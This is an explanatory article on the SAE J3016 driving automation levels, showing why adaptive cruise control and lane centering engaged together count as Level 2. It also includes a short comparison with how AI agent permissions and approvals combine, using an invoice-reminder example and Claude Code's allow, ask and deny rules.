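# How driver-assistance features engaged together reach a higher automation level, and whether AI agent permissions combine the same way

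## Driving levels and AI agent permissions: the background

Engineers, carmakers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE International, an engineering association for the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It first issued J3016 in January 2014 and published the current edition in April 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, which it has marked for revision, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) calls J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy and describes how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers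 use it.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) manages a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, and lane centering manages the steering. With either feature on alone, the car operates at Level 1. With both on, it operates at Level 2. SAE International's public chart of the levels, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), lists lane centering *or* adaptive cruise control under Level 1, and lane centering *and* adaptive cruise control "at the same time" under Level 2.

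*Active Driving Assistance*, a My Car Does What page for ordinary drivers, describes the effect of engaging driver-assistance features together as "one plus one equals Level 2 automation". The result is right, but the slogan hints at the wrong reason. SAE International treats the level numbers as labels for different arrangements between a driver and a machine, and warns against reading Level 4 as "better" than Level 2. The combination reaches Level 2 because of which parts of the driving each feature takes over and which parts stay with the person, not because the numbers add up.

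### What each feature does, and what the driver still does

Conventional cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, whatever the traffic ahead is doing. ACC adds a front sensor that measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. According to Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, the system accelerates to the driver's chosen speed when the road is clear and reduces speed behind slower traffic to keep a minimum gap. If the vehicle in front slows sharply, or another cuts in from the next lane, the system applies limited braking and may warn the driver with a light or a sound. Only some versions can come to a stop and then continue, according to *Clearing the Confusion* (2024), a list of common names for driver-assistance features.

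Lane centering gives continuous steering support to keep the car at or near the middle of its lane. It is easily confused with lane keeping assistance, which steers only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line. *Advancing Driver Assistance Technologies*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, makes much the same distinction, between continual steering and a correction after the car drifts. Other sources use the terms more loosely. An NHTSA web page gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, and Kim and colleagues use that name for a feature that keeps the car centered. SAE International leaves lane keeping assistance out of its levels because the feature intervenes only for a moment. Anyone checking the Level 2 example against a particular car therefore needs to know what the steering feature does, since its name may not make that clear.

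The driver steers when only ACC is on, and works the accelerator and brake when only lane centering is on. Either way the driver also has to watch the road, because a Level 1 feature recognizes and responds to only some events, and only in the kind of movement it controls, speed or steering. In one example from SAE International, a driver notices that ACC is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. In another, a steering feature loses one of its cameras and can no longer detect the lane markings reliably. It displays a malfunction message and switches itself off at the same moment, so the driver has to take over the steering at once.

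The driver in these examples is supervising, which J3016 defines as monitoring the feature, correcting it when it acts wrongly, and doing whatever else the driving requires. NHTSA describes both Level 1 and Level 2 under the heading "You Drive, You Monitor".

### The dynamic driving task

To describe who does what, SAE International needed a name for the whole of the work. It chose *dynamic driving task* (DDT), meaning all the real-time functions required to operate a vehicle in traffic. The definition names six subtasks:

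1. Steering, which J3016 calls lateral vehicle motion control.
2. Accelerating and slowing down, or longitudinal vehicle motion control.
3. Monitoring the driving environment: detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response.
4. Carrying out that response.
5. Planning maneuvers.
6. Making the vehicle conspicuous, with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Strategic decisions, as SAE International calls them, cover whether, when and where to travel and by what route. They fall outside the driving task and stay with the user, even when navigation software helps. Within the task, SAE distinguishes operational work, such as the tiny corrections that hold a car in its lane, from tactical work, such as deciding whether to overtake. The first two subtasks are operational, the third and fourth are both operational and tactical, and the last two are tactical.

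Lane centering performs the first subtask on this list, and ACC performs the second. Each also does a little of the third and fourth, since lane centering has to detect the lane and ACC has to detect the car in front. The driver does the rest.

### Six terms

A *feature* is what a driving automation system does at one level, under the conditions its maker designed it for. Automated parking that the driver supervises is one feature, and the same car may have several others at different levels.

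*Engaged* means switched on and operating now. J3016 has no separate definition of the word, but SAE International contrasts a vehicle whose system is engaged with one whose system is "merely available". If a car has ACC but the driver has not switched it on, the feature is available and the driver is doing all the driving. The level at any moment depends on the features engaged at that moment, regardless of what other features the car has.

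A *sustained* feature responds to outside events and keeps operating between them. ACC is sustained because it regulates speed both when a car cuts in and when the road is empty. Automatic emergency braking is not, because it acts only in an emergency. Conventional cruise control runs continuously, but it doesn't qualify either because it does not respond to anything outside the car. SAE International classes a car with only automatic emergency braking and conventional cruise control as Level 0.

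The third and fourth subtasks, watching the road and reacting to what happens there, are together called *object and event detection and response* (OEDR). In one J3016 example, a driver stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. A dog walks into the car's path, the driver sees it and releases the button, and the car stops. The driver completed the OEDR while the car steered and braked.

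*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. Someone or something then has to resume the driving or bring the vehicle to a stable stop. If ACC fails on the highway, the driver performs the fallback by taking back the whole driving task.

Those conditions are the feature's *operational design domain* (ODD), which can include types of road, weather, time of day, speed and geography. One maker's ACC feature might have an ODD of freeways in fair weather. A feature has a single ODD, however many conditions it includes.

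### The six levels

The table condenses the one in J3016. "System" stands for the driving automation system, and "motion" for steering and speed together.

| Level | Who controls motion | Who completes OEDR | Who performs fallback | Is the ODD limited? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
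| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user who stands ready to take over | Yes |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | No |

Levels 1 and 2 differ only in the column for motion control. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed and the driver handles the other, while at Level 2 the system handles both. The driver's duties in the next two columns are the same at both levels, which is why SAE International states on its chart that people are still driving at Level 2, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

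The larger change comes between Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 3 system performs the entire dynamic driving task. People using a Level 3 feature don't have to supervise it, but they must respond when it alerts them that it needs help. SAE International gives the example of a feature for freeway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and drives around the wreckage. At Level 4, the system would have to be able to stop the car safely without that person.

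In every row, the level describes how the design divides work between a person and a system, which may differ from what people do on a given day. A driver who stops watching the road while ACC is on has neglected the role of driver but still holds it, and the car is still at Level 1. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. J3016 imposes no requirements, so a buyer can learn from the level who is supposed to do what, but not how well or how safely the system does its share.

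### Agents, tools, permissions and approvals

People now also share office work and programming with software, which raises similar questions about who does which part. A language model by itself produces text. An *AI agent* is a language model that works on a task over several steps by using *tools*, which are functions in other software that the model can call, for instance to open a file, search the web or send an email.

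Suppose the owner of a small catering business asks an AI agent to follow up on unpaid invoices. The agent reads the invoices in a folder, saves a list of late customers and what they owe, and emails each of them a reminder. The owner has to decide beforehand how much of this the agent may do. She might let it read and write files in that folder whenever it needs to. This is a *permission*, a standing authorization to perform a kind of action. Because the emails go out under her name, she might ask to see each one before it is sent. Each time she agrees to a draft, she gives an *approval*, a person's consent to one particular action before the agent takes it.

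Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, already works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the Claude model requests a tool, Claude Code checks the request in several steps before anything runs. The user or the user's employer can write rules that allow an action without a question, make the program stop and ask the user, or deny the action. Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. Claude Code makes this decision, not the model. A user's written instructions can change what the model attempts, but only the rules and settings change what Claude Code allows.

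A user can give either an approval or a permission in response to the same prompt. In one example from Anthropic, the agent is about to run a project's test suite, and Claude Code shows the user the exact command. Answering yes is an approval and covers only that run. The user can also answer yes and tell Claude Code not to ask again about test commands of that form. This answer is a permission, because Claude Code saves a rule and applies it in future sessions on the same project. For file changes, a similar answer lasts only until the session ends. Another option switches to a mode in which a software classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

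A course at UT Austin teaches students to set up an agent by deciding what it can access and when it must ask for approval. The caterer has given her agent access to one folder and her email account, and requires it to ask before it sends anything.

Now suppose that after a week of sensible drafts she tires of checking them and lets the agent send reminders without asking. With permission to read invoices, write files and send email, the agent can go from an overdue invoice to a message in a customer's inbox without her doing or deciding anything. Each permission alone would allow much less. An agent that can only read invoices changes nothing. One that can only write files leaves a list for her to act on, and one that can only send email needs her to supply the names and sums.

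That resembles the car with two Level 1 features running together, though the resemblance may be superficial. SAE International deliberately keeps the word "autonomous" out of its levels. The word is hard to avoid when discussing agents, and researchers define it in competing ways. A workable definition of autonomy is how much of a task the agent carries out without a person acting or deciding. By that definition, can permissions that look modest individually give an agent greater autonomy when combined, and is the reason at all similar to why two Level 1 features make Level 2?

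## What J3016 says about features engaged together

The 2021 edition of J3016 implies that two Level 1 features together make Level 2, but does not state it directly. The result follows from combining the definitions of the two levels with a paragraph in the opening scope section.

### Deriving the rule

SAE International defines Level 1 so that a driving automation system controls either steering or speed, "but not both simultaneously", while at Level 2 the system controls both.

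These definitions don't specify whether a level applies to the car, a component, or whatever a button on the steering wheel turns on. In the scope section, SAE International states that the level at any moment "is determined by the feature(s) that are engaged". The optional plural allows for several features being on at once and makes the level depend on all of them.

Suppose a driver on a freeway has ACC on, which puts the car at Level 1, and then turns on lane centering. The car is now at Level 2, because the automation controls both steering and speed while the driver still has to watch the road and respond to what happens there. Level 1 no longer fits because its definition excludes controlling both at once, and Level 0 doesn't fit because the automation is doing a sustained part of the driving. Levels 3 to 5 are ruled out by what the driver still has to do. SAE International treats the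 levels as mutually exclusive and forbids fractions such as 2.5, so the car can't count as Level 1 twice or fall between levels.

Both definitions refer to a single driving automation system, so it matters whether ACC and lane centering count as one system or two. If they were two, each would perform only one subtask, and no system in the car would perform both. SAE International defines a driving automation system as the hardware and software that are "collectively capable" of performing part or all of the driving task, and one system may have several features. The radar and software behind ACC and the camera and software behind lane centering can therefore count together as one system, though the definition leaves open how closely the parts have to be connected to count "collectively."

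SAE International's materials for the public are plainer than the standard. Its public chart (SAE International, 2021) puts lane centering and ACC "at the same time" under Level 2. *Clearing the Confusion*, which SAE International drew up with the motoring association AAA, Consumer Reports and three other organizations, calls the simultaneous use of lane centering and ACC Active Driving Assistance, and a footnote classifies it as Level 2 under J3016. There is little doubt, then, that SAE International intends the combination to count as Level 2, even though the standard never quite states it.

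### The carmakers' version

The explicit statement comes from *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016), the final report of an NHTSA-sponsored project by Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen's American company. The six carmakers worked together through the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) to describe the levels in enough detail for engineers to classify new features, and to propose safety principles and tests for them.

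The CAMP team compared the existing sets of levels, including NHTSA's from 2013 and those of the German highway research institute BASt. It preferred SAE International's first version, from 2014, and worked out the lower levels in more detail. In a section on applying the levels, Tellis and colleagues give the example that J3016 lacks. A system that provides Level 1 lane centering and Level 1 ACC "delivers Level 2 capability when both Level 1 features are engaged simultaneously".

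The same section opens with the general principle that the levels apply to the whole set of driving automation functions a driver can engage at the same time. This holds under any operating conditions and regardless of which system, feature or application "is said to be delivering the function".

That last condition keeps a car's level from depending on how its maker packages the features. Suppose one carmaker sells ACC and lane centering as separate options with separate buttons, and another sells them as a single package with one button. When everything is on, both drivers have handed over the same subtasks and kept the same duties. If the level depended on how the maker divided the features into products, the first car might count as Level 1 and the second as Level 2. Tellis and colleagues classify by function, so both cars are Level 2. One of their stated aims was to give every system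 a unique classification, which a scheme based on product names would not do.

They mention combinations because Level 2 may raise human-factors problems of its own, so it helps to distinguish systems that can become Level 2 in combination from those that cannot. The important line for this purpose is between Level 0 and Level 1, because the driver's role first changes at Level 1. Calling a feature Level 1 therefore partly means that the car could reach Level 2 if the driver added the other kind of control.

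### How the wording changed

The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was an "information report" that gave detailed definitions only for what are now Levels 3, 4 and 5. Even so, the 2014 wording came closer to stating the rule than anything in the later editions. *Automated Driving*, SAE International's two-page summary from that year, describes Level 2 as the work of "one or more driver assistance systems" and notes that "system" can mean a combination of such systems.

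The September 2016 edition, a thorough revision, came out six months after the CAMP report. SAE International credits research by CAMP and by a European project, AdaptIVe, and lists clarifying the distinctions among Levels 0, 1 and 2 as one purpose of the revision. In 2014 the summary table's columns were steering and acceleration, monitoring of the driving environment, fallback, and the driving modes in which the system worked. Tellis and colleagues replaced these with sustained lateral and longitudinal control, OEDR, fallback and operational design domain. The September 2016 table has the same four columns as theirs, and the 2021 table still does. The CAMP report and the 2016 edition also both define sustained operation as continuing "between and across" external events, and both reject giving a level to a whole vehicle. The influence ran in both directions, since the CAMP team had started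 from SAE International's own levels.

SAE International did not adopt the statement about combinations. The 2016 edition omits both the example of two Level 1 features and the principle that it doesn't matter which system delivers a function. It defines Level 2 in terms of "a driving automation system", where the 2014 summary and the CAMP report both had "one or more". The plural most likely seemed unnecessary once a driving automation system meant everything that collectively does the job. The 2016 definition of Level 1 also includes "but not both simultaneously", which is absent from the 2014 summary. This makes the boundary between the levels clearer, but readers now have to infer what the older wording said more or less directly.

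| Date | Document | What it contains on combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2014 | J3016 summary sheet | "One or more" systems perform Level 2, and a "system" may be a combination |
| March 2016 | CAMP report | "One or more systems" perform Level 2; two Level 1 features engaged together deliver it |
| September 2016 | J3016, second edition | "A driving automation system" performs Level 2; Level 1 excludes both kinds of control at once; the features engaged determine the level |
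| June 2018 | J3016, third edition | Same scope paragraph; new example of a car with Level 1 ACC and Level 1 lane centering |
| April 2021 | J3016, fourth edition | Definitions of Levels 1 and 2 as in 2016; scope paragraph and 2018 example kept |

The example that SAE International added in 2018 describes a car with both features fitted, but doesn't say what happens when both are on. The 2021 revision, which SAE prepared jointly with ISO, didn't address this either, and it kept the 2016 definitions of Levels 1 and 2 word for word. According to Brooke and Visnic, in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, the main changes in that edition concerned the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and the terms for remote support of vehicles.

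In March 2026, a standards bookseller still listed the April 2021 edition of J3016 as the latest, and SAE International's catalogue page shows no successor. SAE International's rules call for a review of each technical report at least every five years, which made the next one due by April 2026. A review can lead to a revision or simply reaffirm the existing text. ISO plans to revise its own text, but the plan doesn't specify which passages will change. The revisers could settle the matter by restoring one sentence from the CAMP report, although they would have to decide two questions that the wording of the report and of J3016 leaves open.

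### Both fitted, one switched on

When a car has both ACC and lane centering but the driver has turned on only ACC, the car is operating at Level 1 under J3016, because ACC controls the speed and the driver steers.

The CAMP principle seems to lead to a different answer. Tellis and colleagues apply the levels to the functions a driver *can* engage simultaneously, and this driver can engage both. Read literally, the principle puts the car at Level 2 even when she is steering it herself or the car is parked.

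The rest of their section makes it unlikely that they meant this. In their example, the two features deliver Level 2 capability *when* both are engaged. They then describe an "operating state" that changes as the driver engages none, one or more of the functions, and note that a car with a driving automation system will often be driven at Level 0. They seem to have used "level" for both the most that the system can do at once and what it is doing now. In the example, the car's maximum is Level 2 and its current state is Level 1.

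Tellis and colleagues' approach is meant to let carmakers work out requirements and tests when a design is first proposed, before anyone knows which features a particular driver will have switched on. A safety analysis has to cover the most demanding combination the car allows. If the car's design prevents the two features from being on together, its maximum is Level 1. J3016 is better suited to describing driving on a particular stretch of road, because it ties the level to the driver's role at the time.

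Under J3016, the level can change several times in one trip even though the car's equipment stays the same. Suppose a driver leaves home with no features on, at Level 0. She turns on ACC when she reaches the freeway, which brings her to Level 1, then adds lane centering, which brings her to Level 2. A few miles later the lane markings fade and lane centering switches itself off, so she is back at Level 1 and has to steer again. At her exit she turns off ACC and returns to Level 0. Rating the whole trip "Level 2" would accurately describe what the car could do but misstate what she had to do for much of the way.

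SAE International recommends the phrase "Level 2 driving automation system-equipped vehicle" for a vehicle that has the capability, and "Level 2 driving automation system-engaged vehicle" for one that is using it. These phrases are clumsy, so people understandably say "a Level 2 car" instead. But the short form leaves out whether the system was engaged, which matters most in a crash investigation. A list of the vehicle's equipment would show only which features might have been on.

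### One feature or two

With both features on, the car is at Level 2. J3016 supports describing the driver as using either two Level 1 features or one Level 2 feature.

The example from 2018, which is still in the current edition, supports the two-feature reading. SAE International describes a car equipped with "Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 1 lane centering", and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, but no Level 2 feature. The driver could presumably turn on adaptive cruise control and lane centering together, in which case the only features engaged would be the two Level 1 features. The plural in the scope paragraph also supports this reading, as does the definition of operating a vehicle, in which a driver may have support from "one or more" Level 1 or Level 2 features. In the CAMP example, the engaged features are explicitly two Level 1 features.

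In explaining why the levels are mutually exclusive, SAE International states that a given feature cannot have more than one level. ACC therefore remains a Level 1 feature after the driver turns on lane centering, which is also a Level 1 feature. The car is then at Level 2, although neither engaged feature is a Level 2 feature. These statements are consistent if the level at a given moment belongs to the whole system and the fixed levels belong to its features. SAE International's criteria for the levels can be read this way, since they depend on whether the *system* performs both kinds of control simultaneously. But elsewhere in the same edition, SAE International bases the level on what the *feature* does and describes J3016 as classifying features rather than vehicles. It does not explain how the system's level follows from the levels of its features.

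The alternative is that turning on lane centering ends one feature and begins another. SAE International illustrates its point about exclusive levels with a car that offers four features:

- Level 1 ACC
- Level 2 highway driving assistance
- Level 3 driving in freeway traffic jams
- Level 4 valet parking

J3016 explains that, from the user's standpoint, these features engage "sequentially, rather than simultaneously", even if they share much of their hardware and software. Under this model, a driver who adds steering to speed control leaves the ACC feature and enters the highway assistance feature. The radar still measures the gap to the car ahead, but now as part of the highway assistance feature.

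This is consistent with the definition of a feature, which includes the words "at a given level". The level is therefore part of what defines a feature, and the same speed control can belong to a Level 1 feature at one moment and a Level 2 feature at the next. Another example in the 2021 edition is a Level 2 highway feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a consistent distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centering and ACC do the same when they are on together, and here SAE International counts it as one feature.

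Neither passage is decisive. The remark about sequence concerns four particular features, and SAE International does not extend it to every pair of features. It would also be odd to have valet parking and highway assistance on at once. The 2018 example illustrates a car that needs a driver for part of every trip. It may not have been written with ACC and lane centering running together in mind, so the absence of a Level 2 feature from the list proves little.

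Other descriptions of real products switch between counting several features and counting one. *Clearing the Confusion* defines Active Driving Assistance as the simultaneous use of two "features", and in the next sentence tells the driver to supervise "this support feature". Tellis and colleagues do something similar with Toyota's Automated Highway Driving Assistant, which combined a steering function called Lane Trace Control with a form of ACC that also received speed data by radio from vehicles ahead. They classify that kind of ACC by itself as a Level 1 feature, and the whole assistant as a single Level 2 feature. The number of features makes no difference in their scheme, because the automation controls steering and speed at the same time however the parts are named.

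J3016's definition of a feature slightly favors describing the combination as one Level 2 feature while both are on, but the equipment list in the 2018 example is best read as two Level 1 features that the driver can also use separately. The level and the driver's duties are the same under either description. If the lane markings disappear and the automated steering stops, this can be described as one Level 1 feature switching off while the other continues, or as a Level 2 feature being replaced by a Level 1 feature. In both cases the car goes from Level 2 to Level 1 and the driver takes over the steering.

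Whether the combination counts as one feature or two affects who decides that it is Level 2, because the manufacturer assigns a feature's level. If it is one Level 2 feature, a manufacturer should have designed it that way, specified the conditions in which it works and told drivers how to supervise it. If it is two Level 1 features, a driver can bring the car to Level 2 by turning on the second one, even if nobody designed or labeled the pair as a Level 2 feature.

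## Which combinations change the level and which do not

Turning on a second feature raises the level only if it takes over a part of the driving that the first feature left to the driver. ACC and lane centering meet that condition because one controls speed and the other controls steering. Many other pairs don't, and set notation helps to sort them.

### The union rule

SAE International does not express its levels as a formula, so the notation here is this reference's own. It uses four functions that a system can take over from a person:

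{longitudinal, lateral, complete OEDR, fallback}

Each engaged feature covers some set of these functions. ACC covers {longitudinal} and lane centering covers {lateral}. A feature that covers none of the four has the empty set, written ∅. The union of several sets, written ∪, contains everything found in at least one of them. With ACC and lane centering on together, the union is:

{longitudinal} ∪ {lateral} = {longitudinal, lateral}

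The level depends only on the union.

| Union of the engaged features' sets | Level |
| --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 |
| {longitudinal} or {lateral} | 1 |
| {longitudinal, lateral} | 2 |
| {longitudinal, lateral, complete OEDR} | 3 |
| All four, with a limited ODD | 4 |
| All four, with no ODD limit | 5 |

The rows follow the criteria that SAE International uses to categorize systems. Tellis and colleagues turn similar criteria into five yes-or-no questions for an engineer classifying a new feature. The first is whether the feature performs sustained control of steering or speed, and the last is whether its scope of operation is limited. They apply these questions to one feature at a time, whereas the union rule applies them to all engaged features together. Some sets have no row. For example, {longitudinal, complete OEDR} has none because complete OEDR includes carrying out the response, and some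 responses require steering.

The combined level depends on the union of the functions that the features perform, so a function that two features share counts once. ACC and a second speed-control feature together stay at Level 1 because the driver still steers. Adding the level numbers would wrongly put that pair at Level 2, and would put two Level 2 features at Level 4.

A function belongs in a feature's set only if the feature performs it to the standard J3016 requires. Control of speed or steering has to be sustained, and OEDR has to be complete. To count as performing fallback, the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop whenever necessary. Some Level 2 cars do something similar, braking to a full stop if the driver stops showing signs of supervising, but they remain at Level 2 because their design still relies on a supervising driver. SAE International treats its criteria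 as minimum capabilities, so a car can do more than its level requires without moving up.

### The test cases

| Engaged together | Sets | Union | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC and lane centering | {longitudinal}, {lateral} | {longitudinal, lateral} | 2 |
| ACC and a second longitudinal feature | {longitudinal}, {longitudinal} | {longitudinal} | 1 |
| ACC and automatic emergency braking | {longitudinal}, ∅ | {longitudinal} | 1 |
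| ACC and momentary lane keeping assistance | {longitudinal}, ∅ | {longitudinal} | 1 |
| Conventional cruise control and lane centering | ∅, {lateral} | {lateral} | 1 |
| Parking steering and automated parking speed control | {lateral}, {longitudinal} | {longitudinal, lateral} | 2 |

A hypothetical example for the second row is a feature that reads speed-limit signs and continually adjusts the car's speed to match. Used with ACC, it would make the speed control more capable, but the driver would still steer. Toyota's radio-linked ACC also stays at Level 1, because better information about the traffic ahead does not let the system steer.

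Emergency braking and lane keeping assistance have empty sets because they act only for a moment. This is less obvious for lane keeping assistance, because when a car using ACC drifts toward a lane line and lane keeping assistance nudges it back, software briefly controls both speed and steering. But the driver has to steer before and after the nudge, so her role has not changed.

Adding automated emergency braking to a car with ACC does not change the car's level, but a Level 4 system must be able to brake hard in an emergency to perform the whole driving task. At Level 3 and above, SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system, so a vehicle built only for driverless operation has no separate emergency braking feature.

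### Cruise control with lane centering

The most surprising case in the table is conventional cruise control with lane centering, which is only Level 1. On an open freeway, the driver's feet are off the pedals, and her hands can be off the wheel if the carmaker allows hands-free steering. Physically, she is doing no more than a driver using ACC with lane centering.

The full standard does not count conventional cruise control as Level 2 brake/acceleration support, because only sustained control counts and conventional cruise control does not respond to anything outside the car. It opens the throttle on a hill only because the car's own speed has dropped. The public chart could easily mislead a reader on this point. In the version reprinted in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, Level 2 features provide steering "AND brake/acceleration support to the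 driver". Cruise control works the accelerator, so anyone relying on that phrase could reasonably count it.

Tellis and colleagues exclude conventional cruise control because the driver's role stays the same. She still has to notice every slower car and brake for it herself. With adaptive cruise control, she also watches for slower cars, but the system normally brakes and she steps in when it fails to.

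Conventional and adaptive cruise control may behave identically on an empty road. Their automation level depends on what each would do if another car appeared, so an observer could not determine it from the driver's posture or from uneventful driving.

### Parking

The last row of the table shows that the rule applies to parking features as well as freeway features. In SAE International's example of Level 1 parking, the feature steers the car into a parallel space while the driver works the accelerator and brake. In its Level 2 example, the feature steers, accelerates and brakes.

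Tellis and colleagues describe the change in more detail. In the first version, the car scans for a gap, reports that it has found one, and steers once the driver agrees to park. The driver controls the speed and judges whether the car should move at all. She stops if the steering is about to take the car into a bumper. When the system also controls the speed, she no longer works the pedals, but she still has to judge whether the car should move. The system may move the car more precisely than she could and still fail to detect something in the space. She therefore has to understand the limits of its detection and make up for them, which is why the combination reaches Level 2 and no higher.

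The speed control in this example has to respond to its surroundings. A device that only held the car at a very low speed would be conventional cruise control, so its set would be empty by the same reasoning as before.

### Where the features' conditions overlap

The driver could not use freeway ACC to control speed while parking, because ACC has the right function, {longitudinal}, but the wrong ODD. Two features jointly provide Level 2 only under conditions that both were designed for. The pair performs the union of their functions within the intersection (∩) of their ODDs, which contains only the conditions they share. Together they do more of the driving than either does alone, in at most the same range of conditions and usually a narrower one.

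Suppose a carmaker designs ACC for speeds from 20 to 75 mph and lane centering for speeds from 40 to 85 mph. These figures are invented. The overlap is:

[20, 75] ∩ [40, 85] = [40, 75]

Suppose also that each feature goes on standby outside its range and resumes when the car returns to it. A driver selects both features before setting off and doesn't touch the buttons again.

| Part of the trip | Speed | Features operating | What the driver controls | Level |
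| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential street | 15 mph | None | Steering and speed | 0 |
| Main road | 35 mph | ACC | Steering | 1 |
| City freeway | 60 mph | ACC and lane centering | Neither | 2 |
| Roadworks | 35 mph | ACC | Steering | 1 |
| Rural freeway | 80 mph | Lane centering | Speed | 1 |

Between the roadworks and the rural freeway she accelerates through the overlap, so the car is briefly at Level 2 again. The level changes five times in all. The car is at Level 1 both in the roadworks and at 80 mph, but she has to steer in the roadworks and work the pedals at 80 mph. The level number doesn't show this difference, but the union does, because it is {longitudinal} in the roadworks and {lateral} at 80 mph.

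An ODD can include conditions other than speed, such as road type and weather. According to SAE International, a feature works as designed only when every condition is met, so two features that overlap in speed may still require different road types or weather. Some pairs never overlap. If a speed-control feature for traffic jams worked only below 25 mph, it would never operate at the same time as the lane centering in this example, so the car could not reach Level 2 despite having both kinds of control.

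A maker can also choose a narrower ODD for the combination than the overlap allows. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists traffic jam assist, which combines ACC and lane centering only in freeway traffic jams, as an example of Level 2. A combination that works on every freeway at every legal speed is also Level 2. Tellis and colleagues apply the levels independently of the ODD, and SAE International treats what a system does and where it does it as separate dimensions, although it uses the absence of any ODD limit to define Level 5. In SAE's view, an accurate description of a Level 2 feature must include both its level and its ODD.

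The example assumes that the features go on standby at their limits, but real ones may not. SAE International requires only Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their ODD and prevent operation outside it. Lane centering designed for 40 mph and above might keep steering at 30 mph, and according to Tellis and colleagues, recognizing when the system has reached its limits is part of a Level 2 driver's role. J3016 is unclear about which level applies then. Its scope section bases the level on the features that are engaged, which points to Level 2, but its definitions of Levels 1 and 2 cover only "ODD-specific" operation. The safest conclusion is that the maker designed the pair to provide Level 2 within the overlap, and that outside it the driver is using at least one feature in conditions it was not built for.

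### Why Level 1 and 2 features cannot add up to Level 3

A car might have ACC, lane centering, supervised lane changing and several more features on at once. If all of them are Level 1 or Level 2, the car stays at Level 2 however many there are. No feature at those levels has complete OEDR, so their union cannot contain it.

There is also a practical reason for this, beyond the definitions. Motion control divides into two separate parts, the car's speed and its position across the road, so a system with sustained control of both has all of motion control as J3016 defines it. Watching the road doesn't divide this neatly, because no similarly short list covers the events a driver may meet.

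Let *E* be the set of all events that need a response within some ODD. Suppose ACC can handle the events in set *A*, such as a slower car ahead, and lane centering can handle those in set *B*, such as a bend in the lane markings. Together they handle *A* ∪ *B*. Complete OEDR requires *A* ∪ *B* to equal *E*, and combining two features does not ensure that. A mattress in the road, for example, may be in neither set. More features would make the combined set larger without guaranteeing that it includes all of *E*.

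Even if every event were in one set or the other, the response might be wrong. When a car has stopped ahead and the next lane is free, a driver can brake or go around it. ACC can slow down and lane centering can hold the lane, but neither decides whether braking or going around is better. A Level 3 system has to make every decision of this kind that its ODD requires. Tellis and colleagues give selecting a speed, selecting a lane and planning maneuvers as examples.

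Partial event detection also leaves the driver with all of the watching, whereas partial motion control relieves her of some of the driving. With lane centering on, she can leave the routine steering to the system. But if the system can handle nine events out of ten, she still has to watch for all of them, because she doesn't know which one it can't handle. According to Tellis and colleagues, a Level 2 driver has to pay as much attention to the road as a driver with no automation.

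The difference is clearest in two versions of the same product. *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's slides summarizing the carmakers' project, compares a Level 2 and a Level 3 traffic jam assistant when the car meets something outside the feature's ODD, such as debris falling from a truck. The Level 2 version doesn't have to recognize the problem, because the driver should be watching. The Level 3 version has to recognize that it is approaching its limits and alert a driver who may not be watching, early enough for her to take over. The two versions could steer and brake equally well on an ordinary day. Tellis calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 a "bright line" between low and high automation.

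A carmaker could build a Level 3 feature from the radar, cameras and software of its Level 1 features, since J3016 allows features at different levels to share most of their hardware and software. But it would have to design and test the whole for complete OEDR. The system would also need to check whether it is within its ODD, and to keep driving for at least several seconds after prompting the person to take over. The manufacturer would then assign Level 3 to the result and tell users that they need not supervise it. This would be a new feature with {longitudinal, lateral, complete OEDR} as its own set. A driver cannot create it by switching on every feature in a car whose maker designed each one to be supervised.

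SAE International is just as strict about the step from Level 3 to Level 4. It does not allow anyone to call a Level 3 feature "partial" Level 4 if the feature can reach a safe stop by itself in most of the situations its maker can foresee but still depends on a person in the rest.

### What "higher" means

In a section heading of J3016, SAE International states that the levels are nominal rather than ordinal. Categories are nominal if they are only labels, like blood types, and ordinal if they have an order, like army ranks. If the levels were purely nominal, it would make no sense to call Level 2 higher than Level 1 or to ask whether combining features raises the level.

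Tellis and colleagues order the levels. In their account, higher levels include the functional capabilities of lower ones, and each step up reduces the driver's role in driving or in fallback. SAE International uses the same vocabulary elsewhere in J3016, where it calls Levels 1 and 2 the "lower two" and Levels 3 to 5 the "upper three". It also lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among its changes to the German scheme on which it based its own.

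Under the heading, SAE International makes a narrower claim than the heading itself, that the numbers do not imply a hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The levels can still be ordered by how much of the driving the system takes over, as they are in the union table. The Level 2 set contains both Level 1 sets, the Level 3 set contains the Level 2 set, and so on up to Level 4. Level 5 has the same set as Level 4 and differs only in having no ODD limit.

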